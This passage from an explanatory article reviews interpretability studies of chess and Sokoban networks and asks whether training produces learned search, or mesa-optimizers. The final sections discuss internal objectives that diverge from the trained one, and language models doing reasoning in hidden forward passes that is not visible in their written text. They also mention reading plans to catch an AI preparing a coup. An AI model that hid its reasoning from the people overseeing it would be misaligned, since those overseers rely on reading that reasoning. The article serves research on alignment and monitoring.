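The team also compared the pathways of BT4's two most likely moves across many positions. For each move they took the 100 most influential features, then divided the number of features in both lists by the number in at least one.

| Positions | Overlap |
|---|---|
| All | 7.05% |
| Confident (top move leads by at least 80 points) | 1.63% |
| Confused (top move leads by at most 20 points) | 8.39% |
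| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% |
| Randomly chosen features | 0.17% |

An overlap of 7.05% means that the two lists share about 13 of their 100 features. In confident positions they share about three.

The team then measured influence by switching off an earlier feature and recording the relative change in a later one. In confident positions, the average change was 67.1% when both features belonged to the same pathway and 1.8% when they belonged to different ones. In the later layers, the influential features are also concentrated on the move's starting and destination squares.

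Some of this separation follows from how BT4 works and how the team measured it. The policy scores a move from those two squares, so information about the move has to end up there. Probabilities also have to add up to 1, so a feature that helps one move tends to hurt its rival. If a pathway contains mainly helpful features, few could be in both lists, even if the network compared the two moves closely. In confident positions, the second move has a probability of at most 10%, so it is hardly a serious rival.

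### Comparing candidates or counting votes

Separate pathways are consistent with search, since minimax can also score each move separately and compare only the results. But they aren't evidence of search, because an image classifier could also gather evidence for "cat" and "dog" along separate pathways and pick the higher total without searching.

A search scores each move by the positions it leads to, and ranks checkmate above everything else. A network could instead have many pattern detectors that each add to or subtract from a move's score, and choose the move with the highest total. The missed mate looks much more like the result of adding up scores this way. A one-ply search would have found that taking on h7 is checkmate, and the g2 pawn would have made no difference.

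Some of the votes seem to depend on future moves. Lin's team also traced a position where the winning line is a knight sacrifice on g6 followed by a rook mate on h4, the same line as in Jenner and colleagues' main example. The pathway for the sacrifice includes a cluster of features for rook attacks on h4, and a feature in the last layer carries information from that cluster to g6.

Cruz found something similar in T82. In positions with two good lines, the attention head L12H12 moved information from the third move to the first within each line, but not between the lines. It also did this for winning lines that T82 did not choose. When several checkmates were available, the pattern was less tidy, and the head sometimes moved information between lines. T82 might have been comparing the lines, but nobody has tested this.

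To test whether the network compares moves, one could weaken the evidence for one move and check whether its rival's raw score changes. In a pure vote, that score should change only if the two moves share evidence. The pathways influence each other only slightly, which suggests a vote, but the g2 pawn shows that a single piece can affect several moves.

A head in another chess network shows how one component can affect the scores of moves. Monroe and colleagues trained a family of networks called Maia-3 to predict the moves of human players at a given rating. In the forum post *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3*, Litman (2026) studied a head in the smallest of them that looked like a detector for knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. Removing the head lowered the raw score of knight forks of the king and queen by 2.78 on average. But it hardly affected the same forks by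 pawns, and it raised the scores of bad knight moves that threatened nothing by 0.78. Litman concluded that the head evaluates knight moves in general, and that its most distinctive function is to suppress pointless ones.

The head's first label had come from tests on knight forks alone. Lin's team checked some features more widely, but they based their account of how features combine on a handful of positions in one network, and similar tests may show that some of their labels are inaccurate.

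### Which layers matter as skill rises

Maia-3 takes the players' ratings as an input, so a researcher can change its level of play without changing any weights. In September, Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, used this to find out which layers matter more at higher ratings. The network had 23 million parameters and eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, with 16 heads each. Litman removed each head in turn, recorded the size m of the change in a move's raw score, and calculated the average depth of the heads' influence,

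depth = Σ (layer · m) / Σ m

over all 128 heads. As the rating setting rose from 700 to 2500, this depth increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 for forks by other pieces. It rose at every one of the 18 steps.

Quiet moves and blunders also shifted deeper, blunders by 0.21 to 0.32 layers even as they became less likely, so the shift isn't specific to good moves or to growing confidence. For forks, one head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount at every rating. Two heads in layers 5 and 7 contributed four to eight times as much to knight forks at the highest rating as at the lowest, and ended up with 30% of the total influence. A higher rating seems to keep the early contributions and add weight to later, more specialized ones.

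Litman points out that the shift toward deeper layers resembles how human players plan further ahead as they improve. But a layer does not correspond to a ply of lookahead. If the later layers were extending a line of play, longer mates should shift more than short ones. Litman compared the winning move in each puzzle with the network's best other move and found an extra shift of 0.15 layers for mates in one, 0.10 for mates in two and 0.12 for mates in three, which are too close to tell apart.

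## Does training produce networks that search?

When Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" in 2019, there were no clear examples of one, and they expected learned search mainly in more advanced systems. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (2019), a post containing part of their paper, therefore argues from theory about what would make learned search likely. Researchers can now compare these arguments with what they have found inside chess networks and a much smaller network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

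### Reasons to expect a learned search

The main argument is about variety. Training has to find one set of weights that works in every situation, whereas a search at run time only has to find a good action for the situation at hand. Hubinger and colleagues put this into a toy model. Suppose there are N situations, and each needs a completely different policy. Training supplies a total of P bits of optimization, where one bit is enough to halve the set of policies still under consideration. Building an algorithm that can do x bits of optimization by itself in each situation uses up f(x) of this budget, and training spreads the rest over the N situations. Each situation then gets

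(P − f(x)) / N + x

and training should favour the x that makes this largest.

For example, suppose P is 10,000 bits and, purely for illustration, f(x) is x². With 10 situations, the best x is 5, which raises the total for each situation from 1,000 bits to 1,002.5, so learning to search barely helps. With 1,000 situations, training without search gives each one only 10 bits, while using all 10,000 bits to learn search gives each one 100.

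A second argument is that training tends to favour simple networks, and a general search procedure for finding good actions can be much simpler than a record of the actions. In a complicated maze, for instance, a list of every turn takes more space than an algorithm that can solve any maze. Training might therefore produce a general maze-solver even if it used only one maze. Hubinger and colleagues give chess, Go and shogi as further examples, because these games have an enormous number of positions but the same guided tree search plays well in all of them.

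"Risks from Learned Optimization" also suggests that a network trained to predict people may need some machinery for optimization, since people often optimize, and that it could reuse this machinery for its own optimization. Memory should also help a network learn to optimize, because a recurrent network, which passes activations from one time step to the next, can continue a long computation instead of having to finish it before every output.

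### Reasons against

*Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* also gives reasons to expect the opposite. Developers use far more computation to train many models than to run them. It then makes sense for training to do most of the optimizing and leave behind "a network of highly-tuned heuristics". Any penalty on run-time computation also favors such heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues speculate that the smallest or shallowest circuit that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer.

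Another obstacle is that training may fail to find a search algorithm even if the finished algorithm would do very well. Training changes the weights in small steps, most of which have to improve performance, and a search algorithm may be useless until a large part of it is in place. A hand-written search around the network also reduces the benefit of learning one inside it.

Hubinger and colleagues wrote that relying on precomputed heuristics "does not scale" to Go, chess and shogi, whose best programs at the time used a hand-written tree search. They also considered a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns by trial and error to estimate the value of each action. If someone managed to train a DQN to play chess well within reasonable limits on computation, they thought it would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally, and so become a mesa-optimizer.

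### How the arguments fare in chess

Precomputation has gone far in chess. DeepMind's 270M-parameter transformer gives each move a value, as a DQN would, but it learned from Stockfish's scores rather than by trial and error. It plays online blitz at about grandmaster level, and the Chessformer policy is probably stronger, with only one run of the network per move. But precomputation has limits in chess, since adding even a short search makes Leela's policy much stronger. Nobody has shown that a network needs an internal tree search to play as well as these do.

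Chess positions don't each need their own policy, so an assumption of the argument from variety fails for chess. DeepMind's network solved nearly all of its test puzzles, although very few of them began from a position in the training data. A pattern such as a king trapped behind its own pawns is useful in a vast number of positions. N is therefore closer to the number of different patterns than to the number of positions, and training can cover a much larger share of the patterns. The network of Mészáros and colleagues played badly in strange positions where the usual patterns don't apply, such as those with 15 knights on one side. A search would have handled these positions, but they weren't in the training data, so training did not select for the ability to handle them.

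Whether search is compact depends on how the network has to store it. A tree search is a short program because it runs the same few lines repeatedly. T82 has separate weights in each of its 15 layers, so it would have to learn a step of the search separately in every layer that performs it. A commenter on the post by Jenner and colleagues suspected that this makes look-ahead hard to learn, and pointed out that the accuracy of DeepMind's networks stopped improving much beyond about eight layers. The commenter wondered whether reusing the same weights in several layers would help.

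There is little evidence on whether learning to predict human moves leads a network to search. Maia-3 learned to predict the moves of humans, who do calculate ahead, but Litman found no sign that longer mates depend on later layers of the network than shorter ones do.

T82 suggests that training can reach look-ahead one piece at a time. In some puzzles, a single attention weight has a large effect on the winning move's probability, so part of a look-ahead mechanism can improve play before the rest develops. Comparing several lines probably requires more parts before it helps at all, which might be one reason why T82 contains much clearer evidence of look-ahead than of search.

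Leela's training also differs from what Hubinger and colleagues mostly had in mind, because its policy learns to imitate the results of a tree search. This could encourage an internal search, since searching is the most reliable way to match a search in an unfamiliar position. It could also discourage one, because the network gets a detailed answer for every position, which makes patterns easier to learn, and the hand-written search will compare moves anyway. DeepMind's transformer also learned from the results of a search, so proof that either network searches internally wouldn't show that a network can learn to search when there is no search to imitate.

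### How much search fits into one pass

A network that runs once per move can't search chess exhaustively, whatever it has learned. With about 30 legal moves in each position, there are 27,000 three-ply lines and about 22 billion seven-ply lines. Seven plies is the depth at which Cruz found the last faint signs of look-ahead. T82 holds 49,152 numbers between layers (768 for each of 64 squares), which is fewer than two for each three-ply line and about one for every 445,000 seven-ply lines. The larger Chessformer policy performs 7.6 billion operations per move, or roughly one for every three seven-ply lines.

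Alpha-beta search would need to examine far fewer positions than exhaustive search. With perfect move ordering, the minimum is 929 final positions at three plies and 836,999 at seven. But it skips positions by using the result of one line to decide whether to examine the next, so much of the work has to happen in sequence, and T82 has only 15 layers to do it in.

T82 therefore has to look ahead selectively. If a network considered only the two most promising moves at each ply, it would have 8 lines to follow at three plies and 128 at seven. The same commenter on Jenner's post suggested that a network ought to be able to follow several lines in parallel, since networks can often carry out many computations at once, and these numbers don't rule that out. However, the search would be only as good as the network's choice of moves to consider, and the network would have to choose them by pattern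 recognition. AlphaZero's search is also selective, but it can return to a neglected move if it gets more time.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

The strongest evidence that training can produce something like search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each is on a target. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and may make the level impossible. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained networks on levels with four boxes. The networks learned only from rewards, mainly for putting boxes on targets and for completing the level. They had no built-in model of the rules and no examples of search to imitate.

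The best network is recurrent and has three layers. It runs all three layers three times before each action, using the same weights, and keeps its activations from one action to the next. It therefore has the memory that Hubinger and colleagues expected to help, and it can repeat a step of an algorithm without learning it again.

This network solved 99% of the test levels. Guez and colleagues then made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level, so that it ran more times before its first move. This raised its success rate on a harder set of levels by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory was not laid out like the grid, did not improve with the extra steps. The best network also handled more boxes than it had seen in training, and its performance fell by only 3.5% with seven boxes.

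Guez and colleagues judged planning by these effects and deliberately avoided defining it by mechanism. They asked whether a definition based on mechanism should exclude a network that had learned from examples to emulate a planner almost perfectly. Leela's network raises much the same question in practice, because it learned to match the output of a search.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a network of this design. They would call its behavior planning only if the network formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. To find plans, they trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Drawn as arrows on the grid, the predictions usually formed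 connected routes from boxes to targets.

They then changed the plans in levels they had designed with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added a pattern of activations that the probes classify as "never" at the squares on the short route, and another pattern for the first step of the long route. The network then solved the level by the long route in 90–99% of tests on the player's path and 56–81% of tests on a box's path, depending on the layer they changed. Random patterns of similar size succeeded in at most 34% of tests. Jenner's team has no comparable result for chess.

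The plans also improve with time. When Bush and colleagues made the network wait for five steps, the probes' predictions became more accurate over the 15 extra runs. They also checked snapshots from early in training and found that the network began to benefit reliably from waiting only once the probes could decode its plans well.

| | T82 (chess) | Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 109 million | About 1.3 million |
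| What the policy learned from | A search's visit counts | Rewards |
| Layers in sequence per move | 15 | 9, continuing from the previous move |
| Does extra running time help? | No | Yes, by about 5% |
| Can researchers insert a different plan? | Not shown | Yes, in most tests |

### How the Sokoban network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism. The network keeps many *channels*, each of which is a grid with one number per square. They found that 59 of its 96 channels store parts of a route. A high number on a square in a "right" channel, for example, means that the network will push a box to the right when it reaches that square. The planning works roughly like this:

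1. The network marks the first few squares of possible routes, next to the boxes and the targets.
2. Each time it runs, it extends these routes, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. It extends them more strongly in a straight line than around a corner.
3. Obstacles produce negative numbers. The weights that extend routes also carry these numbers back along a blocked route, which erases its last part and lets another route develop.
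4. If two routes would push a box in different directions from the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

They tested several of these steps directly. Erasing what the 59 route channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the success rate by 57.6%, while erasing it from the other 37 channels lowered the rate by 10.5%. In a level with two equally good routes, one soon suppressed the other, but when the team cut the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active. Multiplying the weights that extend routes by 1.4 let the network solve a level on a 40×40 grid, although it had trained only on 10×10 grids. The main parts of the mechanism also appeared in four other networks the team trained separately.

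### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

Researchers from the same group had been more doubtful a year earlier. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) distinguished a plan, a sequence of future actions, from search, which generates several plans, evaluates them and picks the best. They were confident that the network had plans but concluded, with low confidence, that it did not search. They couldn't find a representation of how good each plan was, and the levels where extra time helped were not the ones where a standard search algorithm has to examine many positions.

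The researchers found that the network sometimes walks in a circle before an irreversible move, which gives it more time to plan. Its plans change 60% faster during these detours than at other times. Extra time at the start of a level mainly prevents hasty moves. In levels that the network solves only with this extra time, it otherwise pushes its first box onto a target about four steps too early. But performance drops slightly if the network waits for more than 16 steps.

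The post *Pacing Outside the Box* had already called the network a mesa-optimizer. In the 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues go further and claim to settle whether mesa-optimizers that act as agents exist. They base this claim on the competition between routes and on the strength of the activations, which they compare to a learned estimate of value. Targets strengthen a route, obstacles weaken it, and the network selects the strongest one.

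This estimate differs from the training reward, which subtracts 0.1 points for each step, because the activations don't record the length of a route. The network usually takes the shorter route only because that route connects to the target first. The team used this to make it take the longer of two routes. The difference is harmless here, but it is an example of a network whose internal objective only approximates the one it was trained on.

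The network comes much closer to Hubinger and colleagues' definition than T82 does. It generates rival routes at run time, weakens those that fail, and picks one. It is less clear that the network has an explicit objective. It chooses between directions at particular squares, and nobody has found a part of it that scores a complete plan for the whole level. Nor can anyone replace its objective with another, as Stockfish's developers did with its evaluation. Whether the strength of a route counts as an objective that the network "explicitly represents" depends partly on how strictly one reads the phrase.

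Sokoban also suits this kind of planning. There is no opponent, the player has only four actions, and a route fits naturally onto the same grid as the level. A line of chess has to allow for the other side's best replies, and the same square may hold different pieces at different points in the line. The chess networks here also aren't recurrent, so it is hard to say how much of their difference from the Sokoban network comes from the game and how much from the design. Bush and colleagues found some signs that a Sokoban network without recurrence builds plans from layer to layer, though this evidence is described as preliminary in a presentation of their work.

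### Can a program plan without wanting anything?

Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, argued that the ability to plan goes together with something like desire. Soares says that an AI "wants" an outcome, in a behaviourist sense, if it causes that outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. This is close to the behavioural definition of an optimizer and makes no claim about what happens inside the AI. Because the real world is full of surprises, a system that succeeds at long and difficult tasks has to keep returning to its target when something goes wrong. Soares adds that this target may differ from the one the developers intended.

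The post uses chess as a side example. A program that wins no matter how you move is steering the game towards checkmate, as though it had that goal.

One reply to the post used the same example to argue against it. The program does nothing to stop someone from flipping the board over or swapping the pieces in the middle of a game. Perhaps it still "wants" to win in Soares's sense, but then knowing that an AI wants something in that sense doesn't help us predict how it will behave in the real world. If the program doesn't want to win, then an AI can make excellent long-term plans without wanting anything.

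A chess engine can deal with obstacles created by any legal move, but it has no representation of people or tables. The reply is therefore right that looking far ahead doesn't by itself give a program goals involving the physical board. The reply is a weaker objection to Soares's main claim, which concerns tasks where obstacles can come from anywhere in a large and poorly observed world.

In chess, a system can also have either planning or this kind of wanting without the other. The rook-ending table "wants" checkmate in Soares's sense, because it reaches checkmate whatever the defender does, but it doesn't plan. In the forgotten puzzles, T82 often represents the moves of a winning line and then plays a different move.

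Another commenter objected that the word "want" changes its meaning during the argument. A language model may suggest good strategies for whatever its user requests and adapt them to obstacles. But then anyone can change what it "wants" by requesting something else, while arguments about AI risk depend on wants that people can't control or test. A further reply distinguished the model from the system around it. The model may have no aims, but a program that keeps prompting it for the next step towards a goal, and carries out the answers, could still pursue that goal persistently. Chess engines show a milder version of this difference, since T82 alone misses thousands of wins that the full engine nearly always finds.

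A later reviewer agreed with the post's main point, that the persistence people want in an AI that can run a company is the same property that others fear, but didn't think it followed that such an AI would be dangerous. For example, the AI might also want to act with integrity, strongly enough to override its other goals when they conflict.

Jenner was similarly cautious about what the Leela results mean for safety, calling them "only mildly useful". Much of the usual worry about learned search concerns a general search with a compact, separate objective, which Jenner had never expected to find in Leela. A commenter hoped that researchers could use the same methods to read an AI's plans, and so catch it preparing a coup, even if it has no explicit objective. Jenner accepted that the objective might matter less than the post had suggested, but expected plans to be harder to read outside chess.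 Chess has simple, known rules, and researchers can use stronger engines to find the line the network ought to be considering. In a realistic case, researchers may have no examples where they know for sure why the AI acted as it did.

The Sokoban results are encouraging on this point. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. But Sokoban shares the advantages that Jenner listed for chess, and a box can move in only four directions.

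### From chess networks to language models

A language model produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, so within a pass it has the same kind of limit as T82. But it can then read what it has written, so it can write out a plan, notice a mistake and try something else. This makes it more like the Sokoban network, which also continues from its earlier work. Bush and colleagues make a similar comparison with DeepSeek-R1, a language model that learned through reinforcement learning to correct itself in its written reasoning.

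If a model writes down several options, compares them and acts on the best, the system is searching, and a researcher can see this without probes. Its objective may also be easy to replace, because a user can ask for something else in the prompt. But the written reasoning is evidence of search only if it determines the answer, and the model may have reached its answer before it wrote anything.

Several of the reasons Hubinger and colleagues give for expecting mesa-optimizers apply more strongly to language models than to chess networks. Language models' tasks are much more varied, and people wrote much of the text that the models learn to predict. Models that reason in writing also use a lot of computation at run time, so they are under less pressure to work everything out in advance. The lack of clear evidence for search in T82 is therefore a poor reason to expect that a language model doesn't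 search.

A model can do part of the work on a hard problem within its forward passes, without showing it in the text it writes. Reading the text therefore tells us less about whether the model searches than it would if models always had to write out their reasoning on hard problems.

A model that solves a hard problem without writing anything down isn't necessarily searching internally. DeepMind's chess networks became stronger as they grew, but nobody has shown that the larger ones look further ahead. A language model that solves a hard problem at once might be comparing several approaches, following a single one, or recognizing a type of problem from its training. None of these processes appears in the text, which is a problem for anyone who relies on reading the model's reasoning. On unfamiliar problems, search should degrade less than recognition.

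In a standard transformer, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, even when the model uses activations from earlier tokens. A chain of steps that each depend on the last therefore can't be longer than the number of layers unless some of it passes through the tokens the model writes. Those tokens don't have to describe the steps openly. A model with many layers can also do a lot before it reaches this limit.

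Researchers could try the methods from the chess and Sokoban studies on this unwritten reasoning, but with less information. In chess, Jenner's team knew the winning line in advance and which squares to examine. A researcher studying the reasoning a language model has left out will often not know what that reasoning is or where to look for it.
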